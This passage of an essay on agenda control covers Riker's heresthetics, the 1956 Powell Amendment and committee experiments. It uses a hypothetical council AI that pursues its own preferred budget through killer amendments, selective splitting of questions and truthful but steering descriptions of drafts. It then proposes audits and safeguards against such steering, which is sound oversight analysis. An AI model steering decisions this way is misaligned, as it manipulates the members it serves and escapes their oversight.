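A council can use the last record the way Thieme used the lobbying registers. Like the members' rankings, the record should be kept from the AI.

An auditor can also test an AI filter by reversing the direction of a real submission and changing nothing else, so that 20 more for parks becomes 20 less. Any rule about deadlines, legal powers or duplicates should give both versions the same verdict. The auditor can run thousands of such pairs, which would be hard to do with a committee chair, using the live filter's model and settings and mixing the pairs with ordinary submissions so that they don't stand out. The test will miss rules that favour some submitters over others, such as a demand for a professional costing that residents can't afford. To detect those,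 the auditor has to compare rejection rates between groups of submitters.

Even if a filter has no stake in the outcome, its mistakes favor whoever likes the default, because every proposal it wrongly blocks leaves the default in place. Members therefore need their own way to release a proposal. In the example council, two signatures would be enough, since two votes can pass anything. Discharge petitions in the House are weaker because members who sign them risk losing committee seats or campaign money. An AI has neither to withhold, so members should be much less deterred from signing, provided that the official who runs the AI doesn't punish them either.

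Members cannot ask for a proposal they have never seen. The House publishes its petitions, and *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026), from the Office of the Clerk of the House, lists the committee, the measure it is holding and the date it received the measure. A council could publish the same details for everything its AI blocks. If the list is too long to read, members could receive a random sample before each meeting. Once members release a proposal, the AI that blocked it should have no part in writing the final text. Otherwise the AI will get a second chance at the proposal, as House committees do in conference.

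## Check how proposals are drafted, bundled and divided

An AI that cannot block proposals or choose the order of votes can still affect the result by choosing what goes into each proposal. It can combine two issues in one motion, split one motion into several, or add a clause that raises a new issue. Politicians have long done all of this, and William Riker spent much of his later career collecting examples.

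### Riker's heresthetics

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) distinguishes three forms of heresthetics in Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). The first is agenda control. The second is strategic voting, in which voters look ahead and choose an option they like less to avoid a worse final result. The third is changing the dimensions, in which someone raises a new issue that splits the existing majority and lets a new majority form.

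Riker took an example of the first two from the Roman Senate. In AD 105 the senators had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Some wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger favoured acquittal, which had the most supporters but not a majority. If the Senate had first voted on whether to punish the freedmen at all, the other two groups would have combined against him. He got the senators to divide into three groups at once, so that the largest would win. The leader of the group for execution then dropped his proposal and joined the group for banishment, which won.

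Riker thought the third form might be the most common. His best-known example is Abraham Lincoln, who in his account broke the Democrats' hold on American politics by putting slavery on the agenda. Northern and southern Democrats could agree on much else, but not on slavery. Kurrild-Klitgaard calls this possibly the most controversial of Riker's cases, but it shows how the method differs from persuasion, because the coalition could split without anyone changing their mind about slavery.

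### The Powell Amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to spend $1.6 billion on 300,000 schoolrooms over four years, according to Time. Two years earlier the Supreme Court had ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

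Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) describes the preferences of the three groups into which Riker divided the House. Most Republicans opposed federal aid to schools, but if aid was given, they wanted it to go to integrated schools. Northern Democrats wanted both aid and integration. Southern Democrats wanted aid, but not if it came with integration.

| | Republicans | Northern Democrats | Southern Democrats |
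|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | no bill | amended bill | original bill |
| Second choice | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Third choice | original bill | no bill | amended bill |

Any two groups together had a majority, so these rankings formed a cycle. Both groups of Democrats preferred the original bill to no bill, Republicans and northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, and Republicans and southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one.

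The totals for the first three votes below come from Voteview, an online archive of congressional votes (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122* and the entries for Votes 121 and 123).

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Share out the aid according to the federal taxes collected in each state | 168 | 250 |
| Adopt the Powell Amendment | 225 | 192 |
| Send the bill back and substitute the administration's programme | 158 | 262 |
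| Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |

Republicans voted for the Powell Amendment by 148 to 46, and Democrats voted against it by 146 to 77. On the final vote, Republicans opposed the bill by 119 to 75, while Democrats supported it by 119 to 105. Dozens of Republicans therefore voted for the amendment and then against the bill that contained it, as Riker's ranking predicts. But the groups were less united than his table suggests. The 75 Republicans who voted for the amended bill either did not rank "no bill" first or did not vote according to that ranking. The former Confederate states had only about a hundred Democrats in the House, so some forty Democrats from elsewhere must have opposed the amendment, perhaps because they foresaw that it would help defeat the bill.

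The order of the votes mattered here too, because the House voted on the amendment first and on the default, no bill, last. The same rule protects the example council from (80,0), but in 1956 it let opponents of school aid defeat a bill by first amending it to make it less popular. Political scientists call such an amendment a killer amendment.

### Whether there was a cycle

A killer amendment requires three majority preferences, according to Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*:

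1. The original bill would beat the default.
2. The amended bill would beat the original.
3. The default would beat the amended bill.

The House voted on the second and third comparisons but never on the first. If a majority preferred no bill to the original, no bill was the stable winner and the amendment made no difference. The vote on the amendment is also uncertain evidence of what members preferred, because opponents of aid may have voted for an amendment they disliked in order to sink the bill. In that case, the original bill could have been the stable winner, defeated by strategic voting. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist at the University of California, San Diego, writes in *Assuming irrational actors* (2003) that Riker's first account left open whether there was a natural cycle or strategic voting of this kind. Riker later dropped the claim of a natural cycle.

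Most of the dispute is about the first comparison. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 all questioned Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the original bill. If that assumption is wrong, the bill had no majority for the amendment to break up and would probably have failed anyway.

The best evidence for Riker comes from whip counts, the private tallies that party leaders make before a vote. C. Lawrence Evans, whose archive *Whip Counts* covers more than 650 of them, found with colleagues that many southern Democrats had told their leaders they would vote for the unamended bill or were leaning that way. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that this support was enough to pass the bill easily. The leaders asked about the vote that never took place, so their tally is more useful than guesses based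 on other votes. But for a member from a segregated district, voting for federal aid on the record was riskier than promising party leaders to do so.

The next year offers evidence on the other side, because an unamended bill failed. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that on 1 August 1957 the House rejected an anti-segregation amendment to a new school bill. The House then killed the bill anyway, by only 208 to 203. However, this was a different bill in a newly elected House.

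The 1957 vote matters more for judging motives. To save the bill, Northern Democrats who looked ahead in 1956 should have voted against the amendment. Riker's second explanation was that they could not justify such a vote to constituents who supported desegregation. Mackie replies that the same members did vote against the amendment in 1957, which he thinks refutes this explanation. Their votes show that constituent pressure was not overwhelming, but members may still have feared it in 1956 and learned from the defeat.

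Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, tested whether members expected the amendment to kill the bill. They used 452 House votes to place members and policies on a map with a left-right axis and a civil rights axis. If members expected the amended bill to fail, a vote for the amendment was in effect a vote for no bill, so the amended bill and no bill should lie at the same point on the map. A model that let the two points differ fitted the votes much better than one that forced them together. The points were far apart for both groups of Democrats and nearest for Republicans, though the estimates for Democrats were imprecise. This is a reason to doubt that members planned to defeat the bill through the amendment. A cycle may still have existed, since members can be in one without noticing.

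The amendment also did not always defeat a school bill in the House. In 1960 the House adopted it by 218 to 181, according to Voteview, and passed the amended bill by 206 to 189. The bill then died because the amendment would have provoked a southern filibuster in the Senate, as Time's *The Congress* explained. By 1961 Powell chaired the House education committee, and a senator quoted him in the Congressional Record as saying he would not offer such an amendment because he was confident it would kill the legislation.

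Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after an amendment passed. They found only five likely killer amendments, including Powell's. Human legislators may rarely kill a bill this way because leaders can keep an amendment off the floor and the bill's supporters can vote it down. An AI that drafts amendments for a small council may face neither obstacle.

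### A killer amendment in the example council

Suppose C proposes (5,25), which would beat the default of (20,20) with the votes of A and C. The AI wants (80,0), so it prefers the default. It can't block C's proposal, but it can suggest amendments, and it suggests (10,5). The default is voted on last.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (20,20) | 800 | 2000 | 2000 |
| C's proposal (5,25) | 650 | 3650 | 1250 |
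| Amended proposal (10,5) | 125 | 2525 | 3125 |

A and B are closer to (10,5) than to (5,25), so they adopt the amendment. B and C prefer the default to the amended proposal, so the council keeps the default. A corresponds to the northern Democrats, B to the Republicans and C to the southern Democrats.

The AI could truthfully introduce its amendment as doubling the extra money for transport and halving the total cost of the proposal. A could save C's proposal by voting against the amendment, but only if A knows that B will vote against the final version. To help A, the council could hold an indicative vote between the original proposal and the default before it considers any amendments. A similar vote in 1956 would have made most of the later argument about the Powell Amendment unnecessary.

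### What a majority result means

Riker used cases like this to argue against "populism". The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* explains that he used the term for the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. He began with the fact that reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and that every method violates some standard of fairness. He added that politicians often manipulate results and that observers usually cannot tell when they have. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes him as writing that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

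If so, nobody can treat a majority result as the people's will. Riker thought that populism fails "merely because it is empty". *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) takes these words as its starting point. Riker still accepted a modest kind of democracy, which he called liberal, in which voters can remove officials at regular intervals even if nobody can say what the voters collectively want.

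The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Bet On It that Riker moved too quickly from what can happen to what does. Riker believed that cycles were nearly everywhere but hard to see. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that Adrian Van Deemen later surveyed 265 collective decisions and found cycles in about 9% to 10% of them, while a study of Danish local elections found probable cycles in the choice of four mayors out of 97. Cycles are common enough in these studies to matter, but far too rare to support Riker's conclusion.

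Mackie gives the fullest reply in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009). He argues that cycles are absent or trivial among large electorates, and that common voting methods mostly agree when researchers apply them to real preferences. He also argues that it is a mistake to infer that someone could manipulate every vote undetected because they could manipulate any single vote undetected. Over many votes, observers can still learn roughly what people want. He thinks equal access to the agenda would remedy whatever power agenda setters still have. *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a review of his earlier book, praises this kind of factual work but finds Mackie less convincing on why Riker's theory is wrong.

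Mackie's reply is strong for mass elections but weaker for a committee whose proposals all come from one system. His point about many votes works best when different people set the agenda at different times, so their manipulations do not all push the same way. One AI that drafts every motion for years may push the same way each time. Such a committee has also given up the equal access to the agenda that Mackie recommends.

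Riker's premise is weaker here too, because manipulation by software need not stay hidden. A council that keeps the AI's rejected drafts and the council members' rankings can work out what would have happened under another draft. Nobody could do that from the conversations in which party leaders plan an amendment.

In 1983, by contrast, Nicholas Miller welcomed the cycles. As Mackie summarises his argument, people in a plural society belong to many overlapping groups, so opponents on one issue are allies on another. That variety of preferences makes cycles likely. Because cycles leave no majority safe, today's losers can hope to win later on the same issue, which gives them a reason to accept defeat and stay loyal to the democratic system.

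Mackie replies that Miller faces a dilemma. If cycles let policy go anywhere, extreme minorities can win, but the resulting policies would anger more people than they satisfied. If policy stays near the centre, as Miller's own work on the uncovered set implies, an extreme minority never really wins. Mackie adds that winners can change without any cycle. If five members are placed like the dots on a die, as in the five-member council before one member moved, the central member can form a majority with any two of the other four. All six possible coalitions would choose the same central policy, so members can take turns in the majority without changing the result.

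Even if Miller is right, the benefit he describes depends on losers being able to reopen the question and propose something else. When majority preferences cycle among X, Y and Z, a permanent agenda setter can end the voting at the same option every time. The losers then have no hope of winning later, even though majority preferences are as unstable as Miller describes.

### Voting on one issue at a time

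In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle starts from McKelvey's theorem and looks for stability in the rules instead of in members' preferences. When members vote on one issue at a time, Black's result applies to each issue separately. They settle on the median figure for each issue in turn, and the combination is stable in the sense that no proposal to change a single issue can win a majority.

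The guarantee requires a rule against proposals that change two issues at once, because such a proposal may beat the stable policy. Legislatures come close to this rule when they give each committee its own subject and require amendments to stay on the subject of the bill. The result is simplest if what a member wants on one issue does not depend on the outcome on the other, as with members who judge policies by distance. If B wanted more parks only when buses could reach them, the result could also depend on which issue members voted on first.

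The stability such a rule provides is an improvement over a sequence of votes that can end anywhere, but somebody must decide what counts as one issue.

### Two ways to divide the same budget

The example council can vote on transport and then on parks. It can instead vote on total extra spending and then on how to divide it, which means choosing the difference between the two budgets. Either pair of questions allows every possible budget.

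| Question | A wants | B wants | C wants | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Parks | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Transport minus parks | 0 | 60 | −60 | 0 |

Separate votes on transport and parks give (0,0), which is what A wants, while separate votes on the total and the difference give (30,30). In each case a majority supports the outcome of every vote, and no later proposal on either of the questions voted on can change the result.

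B and C both prefer (30,30) to (0,0), since their squared distance is 1800 from the former and 3600 from the latter. But A and B prefer (30,0) to (30,30), and A and C prefer (0,0) to (30,0), so the three policies form a cycle and (30,30) isn't the true majority choice. Neither way of dividing the question is neutral, because the first favours A, who wants to spend least, and the second gives B and C the total they want but forces them to share it.

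Splitting the question can even produce a policy that would lose to the default. B and C would defeat a single motion to cut both budgets from 20 to 0, because they prefer (20,20) to (0,0). But if the council votes on each budget separately, A and C cut transport to 0, and A and B cut parks to 0. Looking ahead doesn't help B and C, because each does better by voting to cut the other's budget, whatever happens to their own. They would need a binding agreement to reject both cuts.

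Having the council vote on how to divide the question only moves the problem. Riker objected in 1980 that members choose their rules as well as their policies, so those who lose under a rule will try to change it. The council could, for example, replace the simple total with a weighted one in which a thousand for transport counts more or less than a thousand for parks. Three such weightings, each followed by a vote on the remaining question, lead to about (27.5,18), (15,26) and (24,12). A and C prefer the second result to the first, A and B prefer the third to the second, and B and C prefer the first to the third, so majority preferences now cycle among ways of asking the question.

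The power to divide a question is limited. With an odd number of members who vote by distance, each separate vote puts policy on a median line, and every median line touches the yolk. If the two lines are at right angles, as they are for both pairs of questions above, the result lies within about 1.41 yolk radii of the yolk's centre. That limit is 25 for the example council, and (0,0) is that far from the centre. For the five-member council with a yolk radius of 1.9, the limit is less than 3, so it hardly matters how the AI divides the question. When there is a stable winner, every such division leads to it.

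The best pair of questions available to the AI leads to about (28,19), which is 55 from its favourite policy, while the default is 63 away. Dividing the question is therefore a much weaker tool than a majority path, but much harder to notice because it needs no swings in policy.

### What to check in a draft

The AI could write that one motion in the first pair returns transport spending to its previous level and the other does the same for parks. It could write that one motion in the second pair sets the total at the figure two of the three members want and the other divides it equally. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reviewer who checks the draft for false or misleading statements will approve either, although the two pairs lead to budgets that differ by 60 thousand.

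If an AI's template calls for one motion per budget heading, the council will end up at (0,0) every time. An operator who chose that template to keep motions short would have favoured A without knowing it. Some lawmakers already use AI to draft bills, and a drafting pattern like this could spread to every body that uses the same system.

A council should therefore ask the AI for the other obvious ways to bundle or split a proposal, and have someone else work out what policy each would produce. If the policies are all roughly the same, the choice is harmless. If they differ, members should see the possible results before they choose the questions. Many assemblies let any member demand separate votes, but that right is not enough by itself, because separate votes produced (0,0).

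A final vote on the whole package against the default would prevent that outcome. B and C would reject (0,0) and keep (20,20), but they would accept (30,30), which is slightly better for both. Such a vote also makes killer amendments possible, so the council needs the indicative vote on the original proposal too.

The AI should mark every clause that raises an issue the original proposal didn't address, and the member who submitted the proposal should decide whether the clause stays. Such a clause can split the proposal's supporters, as Powell's may have done, and with real-time control, a third issue can give the agenda setter complete control. Marking matters most when the clause is popular, because members have good reason to vote for it and few will ask whether the proposal can still pass once it is added.

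An auditor can also test the drafting AI by swapping the words "transport" and "parks" throughout a real case, including in the members' preferences, and asking for a new draft. A neutral drafter should divide the question in the same way, with the labels swapped. If the AI keeps choosing the division that favours transport, it is biased towards transport. This test will not detect a template that treats both labels alike but happens to favour members who want less spending, so the auditor should also reverse which members want more spending and which want less.

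## Weigh the evidence from committees and legislatures

The three-vote route to (80,0) works if A, B and C behave as the models assume. Real members might refuse to follow the agenda setter, and real setters might use less power than they have. Researchers have tested the theory on a flying club, paid laboratory volunteers and legislatures.

### A flying club chooses its aircraft

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club whose members had to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. Both men had preferences about the aircraft and a chance to shape the agenda. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, set out the theory they used, and the account of the club appeared in 1977 as *Agenda Influence and Its Implications*. They went about it in five steps:

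1. They waited until early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly, and the club would meet only once and decide by majority vote.
2. Since the club could not vote on every fleet, they broke the choice into a series of questions, each of which would eliminate a whole group of fleets.
3. They predicted how members would answer. A member choosing between two groups of fleets finds good and bad ones in both. Levine and Plott assumed that some members would go for the group containing their favourite, some would avoid the group containing the fleet they liked least, and others would take the group that was better on average.
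4. They picked the series of questions whose predicted answers led to the fleet they wanted.
5. The club worked through the questions at its meeting and chose that fleet.

The method also works on the example council. In the council's first cycle, option X raises only the transport budget, Y raises both budgets, and Z raises only the parks budget. A clerk could start with any of three natural questions and settle whatever remains with a second vote.

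| First question | Result if members go for the group with their favourite | Result if members avoid the group with their least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Should transport spending rise? (X or Y against Z) | Y | Z |
| Should parks spending rise? (Y or Z against X) | Z | X |
| Should both budgets rise? (Y against X or Z) | X | Y |

On the question about transport, if members vote for the group that contains their favourite, A says yes for X and B says yes for Y, and Y then beats X. If members vote to avoid their worst option, A says no to avoid Y and C says no to avoid X, so the council gets Z. All three questions sound neutral, but the clerk can get any of the three budgets by choosing which question to ask, provided the clerk knows how members handle a vote between groups.

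One meeting cannot show what the club would have done under another agenda. In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix participants' preferences by paying them according to the option their group chooses, and then change only the agenda. Plott and Levine (1978) did this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* and concluded that "within a range of circumstances" someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control the decision. They added that nobody yet knew the boundaries of that range. The effect is easy enough to repeat that Holt and Anderson (1999) made it a classroom exercise in *Agendas and Strategic Voting*. Students vote on which projects to fund, and different agendas produce a cycle and more public spending than is efficient.

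### Whether voters learn to look ahead

The same agenda can produce different results depending on whether members look ahead. If the council votes on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, short-sighted members choose Z, but members who look ahead choose X, because A and B both see that Y would lose to Z.

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, tested whether people vote short-sightedly or strategically when a committee votes on a fixed sequence of two-way choices. Participants voted short-sightedly at first and strategically more often as they gained experience. Keeping preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than telling everyone how many voters held each set of preferences.

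So a council that has published its members' rankings should not assume that they will now notice how an agenda steers the result. Members seem to learn this by going through the same conflict several times, as a standing committee does when it settles a similar budget every year. Members of a citizens' panel that meets once don't get that chance, and an AI that sequences votes for hundreds of such panels would gain experience that none of its voters have.

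### Committees that write their own proposals

The best-known committee experiments had no agenda setter. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, gave each of five members a private payment schedule based on which point on a blackboard the committee chose. The committee started at a point that paid everyone poorly. Any member could propose another point, the members voted, and the winning point became the new default. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

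Palfrey (2014) reports in *Experiments in Political Economy* that Fiorina and Plott compared 16 theories, and that the stable winner, where there was one, predicted the results best. Few committees chose exactly that outcome (7 of 40 in one series and 3 of 10 in another), but most ended close to it. Results varied more when the payments were small. Plott later found the same pattern in committees of 23 to 45 members.

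Fiorina and Plott then moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that no stable winner existed. The results still clustered, despite McKelvey's theorem, and their variance was less than half that of the low-payment committees that had a stable winner.

This is weaker evidence against McKelvey than it looks. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) repeated both designs in *Stopping rules for majority voting* and reported the members' ideal points. The member's ideal point moved from (39,68) to (51,59), a small shift given that the five points spread over an area 140 wide and 77 high. The yolk of the altered committee has a radius of about 7, so one vote can move policy at most about 14 further from the yolk's centre. Moving policy from the centre to the ideal point of the most distant member, at (165,32), would take at least nine votes. Nobody in the room could arrange that sequence,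 because any member might propose a return to the middle.

Policy may drift to the middle even if nobody aims for it. Grofman and Feld cite work in which a series of votes on random proposals settles in a small area around the yolk.

### Tests of the uncovered set

Since outcomes cluster even without a stable winner, researchers have looked for a theory that predicts where they will fall. The uncovered set is the leading candidate. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, tested it with groups of five at computers and groups of 35 using paper forms. In the small groups, the computer gave a randomly chosen member 90 seconds to make a proposal, move to adjourn or pass. Outcomes overwhelmingly fell in or near the uncovered set. When the experimenters changed the members' preferences, the set moved and outcomes moved with it. Majorities could still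 overturn a result inside the set, so Bianco and colleagues describe majority rule as unstable within limits.

This is less impressive when the uncovered set is large. Palfrey points out that without a stable winner, the uncovered set often covers much of the area that contains every policy the members would not unanimously replace. A theory that allows most reasonable outcomes will rarely be wrong. Dougherty and colleagues ran 24 groups on the version without a stable winner. All 24 ended inside that larger area, 15 in the uncovered set and seven in the yolk. A council can use the uncovered set as a rough guide to where its debates are likely to end, but not as a firm limit, since nine of the 24 groups ended outside it.

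### What a chair's powers change

Small procedural powers can move outcomes a long way. Kormendi and Plott took a Fiorina and Plott committee that had a stable winner and made one member a "convener" who could offer or block proposals. No change could pass without the convener, so every policy on the line between the old stable winner and the convener's ideal point became unbeatable. Palfrey reports that committees ended close to that line, and that when another member became convener, outcomes moved to the new line. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) found that the set of unbeatable policies predicted choices fairly well under every procedure they tried.

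The power to end the meeting matters too, even when the chair cannot choose the proposals. Dougherty and colleagues gave this power to the member whose favourite outcome lay furthest from the stable winner, at a distance of 131. A computer picked the proposer at random in every round. They compared these groups with other groups that voted to adjourn or stopped after 15 minutes.

| Who ends the voting | Average distance from the stable winner | Average distance from the distant member's favourite | Average rounds |
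|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| The clock | 22.6 (4.4 without one group) | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| The distant member | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

Chairs who held out longer did no better, and one kept a group voting for 98 rounds. When there was no stable winner, theory predicted that the chair would get exactly her favourite policy, but the average distance between that policy and the groups' final choices was 108. The power to adjourn therefore gives the chair some influence, but much less than the theory predicts.

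Fiorina and Plott's records show that a committee's decision can depend heavily on when voting stops. In 17 of their 40 committees with the first set of preferences, a proposal beat five or more rivals but did not become the final decision. If members had behaved the same way under it, a rule that ended the meeting after five straight wins would have changed all 17 results.

The group that distorts the average for the clock faced a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In theory, whoever proposes first should wait until time is about to expire and then propose their own favourite, so that the others must choose between it and the bad default. The group's distant member was the only one of 17 first proposers to try this, waiting almost 15 minutes and standing to gain about $15. Three of the other four voted no, although the offer would have paid each of them slightly more than the default, in every case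 by less than a dollar. One wrote that letting the proposer win would have been "utterly repulsive to me".

This evidence comes from only one group, and revenge cost less than a dollar, but it suggests that members punish an agenda setter whose tactics they can see. They are more forgiving when they can't see the tactics or when the agenda setter gives something back. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals, each of which could pass or fail. Members traded votes in a way that favoured early proposals. Chairs who controlled the order used it for their own benefit, and the others punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. An AI without a vote cannot return favours by voting, but one that also drafts proposals could reward a member with a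 favourable clause.

Members may also feel that nothing is wrong. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob let a designer choose groups' subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The designer could use these choices to move decisions towards the designer's own preferences, much as theory predicted, and participants thought the process was fair. Asking council members whether they are happy with their AI's agendas would therefore not reveal this kind of steering.

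### Chairs and money in legislatures

The stakes are higher in legislatures, but researchers have less control over the conditions. In papers from 2016 and 2018, Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler compared members of the US Congress with themselves before and after they gained or lost a post, so that differences between districts would not explain the results. They found that an ordinary committee seat brought little benefit, while chairs had disproportionate influence. Ali and colleagues cite this as a sign that whoever controls procedure gains power, even though legislators are experienced and look ahead.

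Alexander Fouirnaies found in 2018 that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Donors have a financial reason to work out which legislators have influence, so their spending is useful evidence of what professionals believe agenda power is worth, though it does not measure what that power achieves.

Neither finding separates agenda control from the other advantages of a chair, who also has staff, information and colleagues who want favours. Oregon's change to the default for school budgets is better evidence on this point. In laboratory experiments the cause is clear, but the stakes are a few dollars. The case for agenda power rests on the agreement between laboratory and field evidence.

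### Tullock's question

In 1981 Gordon Tullock asked why politics is so stable if majority rule is as unstable as the theorems imply. *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (Sauermann 2021) starts from the same puzzle, since large and arbitrary shifts of policy are rare. Tullock's answer was vote trading, and others have offered at least five more explanations.

Shepsle and Weingast replied to Tullock that institutions make majority voting stable. Grofman and Feld list the main devices: a rule that amendments must stay on the subject, a compulsory final vote against the default, a budget limit, and a closed rule, which bars amendments. Fiorina and Plott's committees had almost none of these, yet their decisions still clustered. Rules therefore cannot fully explain the stability, but the convener experiments show that they matter.

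Party leaders can hold their members together and keep divisive bills off the floor. According to anonymous reading notes archived from Wikisum, a 2010 paper by Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins treats these as separate explanations, along with a third, that members vote as they prefer. If leaders get their way by keeping bills off the floor, the resulting stability comes from agenda control, so it is not evidence against agenda control.

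Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single left-right line predicts most recorded votes in the US Congress. If members' preferences lie along one line, the median position is stable under majority voting. But leaders decide which questions reach a recorded vote, and they have reason to avoid those that split their own side. The pattern may therefore partly reflect the leaders' choice of questions rather than the members' preferences.

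Rick Wilson and Roberta Herzberg charged every committee member a fixed fee whenever a proposal passed. Palfrey explains that a small fee is enough to create a stable winner where none existed, because members will not pay it for a tiny improvement. Some participants seem to have voted against changes they liked because they feared the fees that later changes would bring. When a stable winner already existed, the fee made outcomes more scattered, and some committees never left their bad starting point.

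**Fairness.** Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller designed a choice in which the stable winner differed from the option that paid everyone reasonably well. Groups of three chose the fair option in eight of ten trials and the stable winner in two. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to care about fairness. If members ignore differences in payment below some threshold, both options are stable. Sauermann favors the fairness explanation and argues that tests of the uncovered set wrongly assume purely selfish voters. In his experiments, he changed how fair the available policies were while keeping the uncovered set in place, and the outcomes followed the changes in fairness.

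The threshold explanation matters for the example council because the AI's route to (80,0) relied on tiny gains. The first vote moved the policy only 0.8 closer to the ideal points of B and C. If members refused any change worth less than 1, that route would fail, but the AI could search for one with larger gains. The table gives each member's plain distance to each policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Passes with the votes of |
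|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | (default) |
| (21,−16) | 26.4 | 42.2 | 78.8 | A and B |
| (73,38) | 82.3 | 40.2 | 76.2 | B and C |
| (80,0) | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | A and B |

Everyone who votes for a change here gets at least 1.8 closer to what they want, and the AI still needs only three votes. A high enough threshold would stop any agenda, but it would also keep bad defaults in place.

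### If proposing becomes nearly free

Agenda effects are repeatable, and have appeared in a club, in laboratories and probably in Congress. No one has found majority votes that wander without limit across the policy space. But none of these experiments let one person write every proposal, know everyone's preferences and call as many votes as they liked. An AI agenda setter could do all three, so whether past restraints would hold for it needs to be checked separately.

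An AI removes the effort of writing a proposal, but voters still need time to read it and vote on it, and changing policy is still disruptive. Herzberg and Wilson's fee more closely imitated that disruption.

Low dimensionality is probably the weakest restraint. It held partly because raising a new issue took effort and party leaders discouraged doing so. A drafting system can add a second issue to every motion without that effort.

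Party leaders could still tell their members how to vote, but they would find it harder to control what reaches the floor if every member and lobbyist could submit hundreds of bills. They would be tempted to install a filter, with the problems that brings. Rules would hold up better. A final vote against the default works as well after a thousand drafts as after two. A rule that amendments must stay on the subject could also remain in force, but somebody would have to apply it to every draft, so the work would grow with the number of drafts.

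Fairness still limits the agenda setter as long as members can see who gets what, because it depends on the voters and not on the supply of proposals. It may limit software less reliably than it limits a person. The members who turned down the last-minute offer were angry at someone in their group, and it is unclear whether they would have been as angry at a scheduling system.

The limit set by the yolk does not depend on how many drafts exist. If a body has a small yolk and holds four votes a year, it is safe from long agendas no matter how many proposals its AI can write.

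AI could remove or strengthen the pull towards the centre. In the experiments, the pull came from many people with different aims making proposals, and a single system that wrote all the drafts would remove it. If every member had their own drafting tool, proposals would be easier to make, which might strengthen the pull by helping members move policy back.

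## Examine what a real AI agenda setter does

Whether the restraints on human agenda setters also hold for an AI depends on the system. Four questions are worth asking about any of them:

1. How much discretion does it have over what members vote on and in what order?
2. What does it know about how members will vote?
3. Can it adapt its proposals after each vote?
4. What is it trying to achieve?

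The AI on the example council is worrying on all four counts. It writes and orders the proposals, knows every member's ideal point, can respond to each result, and pursues a policy that only B would vote for over the default. The Italian Senate's software, probably the best-documented AI of this kind in a legislature, is reassuring on nearly all of them.

### How much discretion it has

The Italian Senate has used its amendment manager, GEM (short for *Gestore EMendamenti*), since 2016. It takes in senators' amendments, sorts them and prepares the booklet that committees and the full chamber use when voting. *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025) reports that the Senate voted on more than 700,000 amendments between 2001 and mid-2025. Officials sometimes have only a few hours, often at night, to put thousands of amendments in order.

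GEM applies an order that the Senate has already chosen. Article 102 of Senato della Repubblica's *Rules of the Senate* puts each amendment to a vote before the article it would change. Deletions come first, followed by the amendments that differ most from the original text. Araco, Battistoni and colleagues (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato*, the longer version of the same study, explain that GEM finds the words each amendment would change and assigns it to one of six classes, which come up in this order:

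1. deletions of the whole text
2. replacements of the whole text
3. deletions of part of the text
4. replacements for a deleted part
5. additions to part of the text
6. additional articles

GEM classifies each amendment separately, so a late amendment doesn't affect the others. Officials then check and approve the order. In 2021 the Senate compared GEM, its own program, with several based on machine learning, and GEM sorted better and faster.

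The principle behind the order is much older than the software. Verrigno (2026), in *Quando il Parlamento incontra la "tecnica"*, traces it to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted assemblies to start with the amendments furthest from the original text and end with the nearest. Members would then spend less time arguing over whose amendment came first and more on the text itself.

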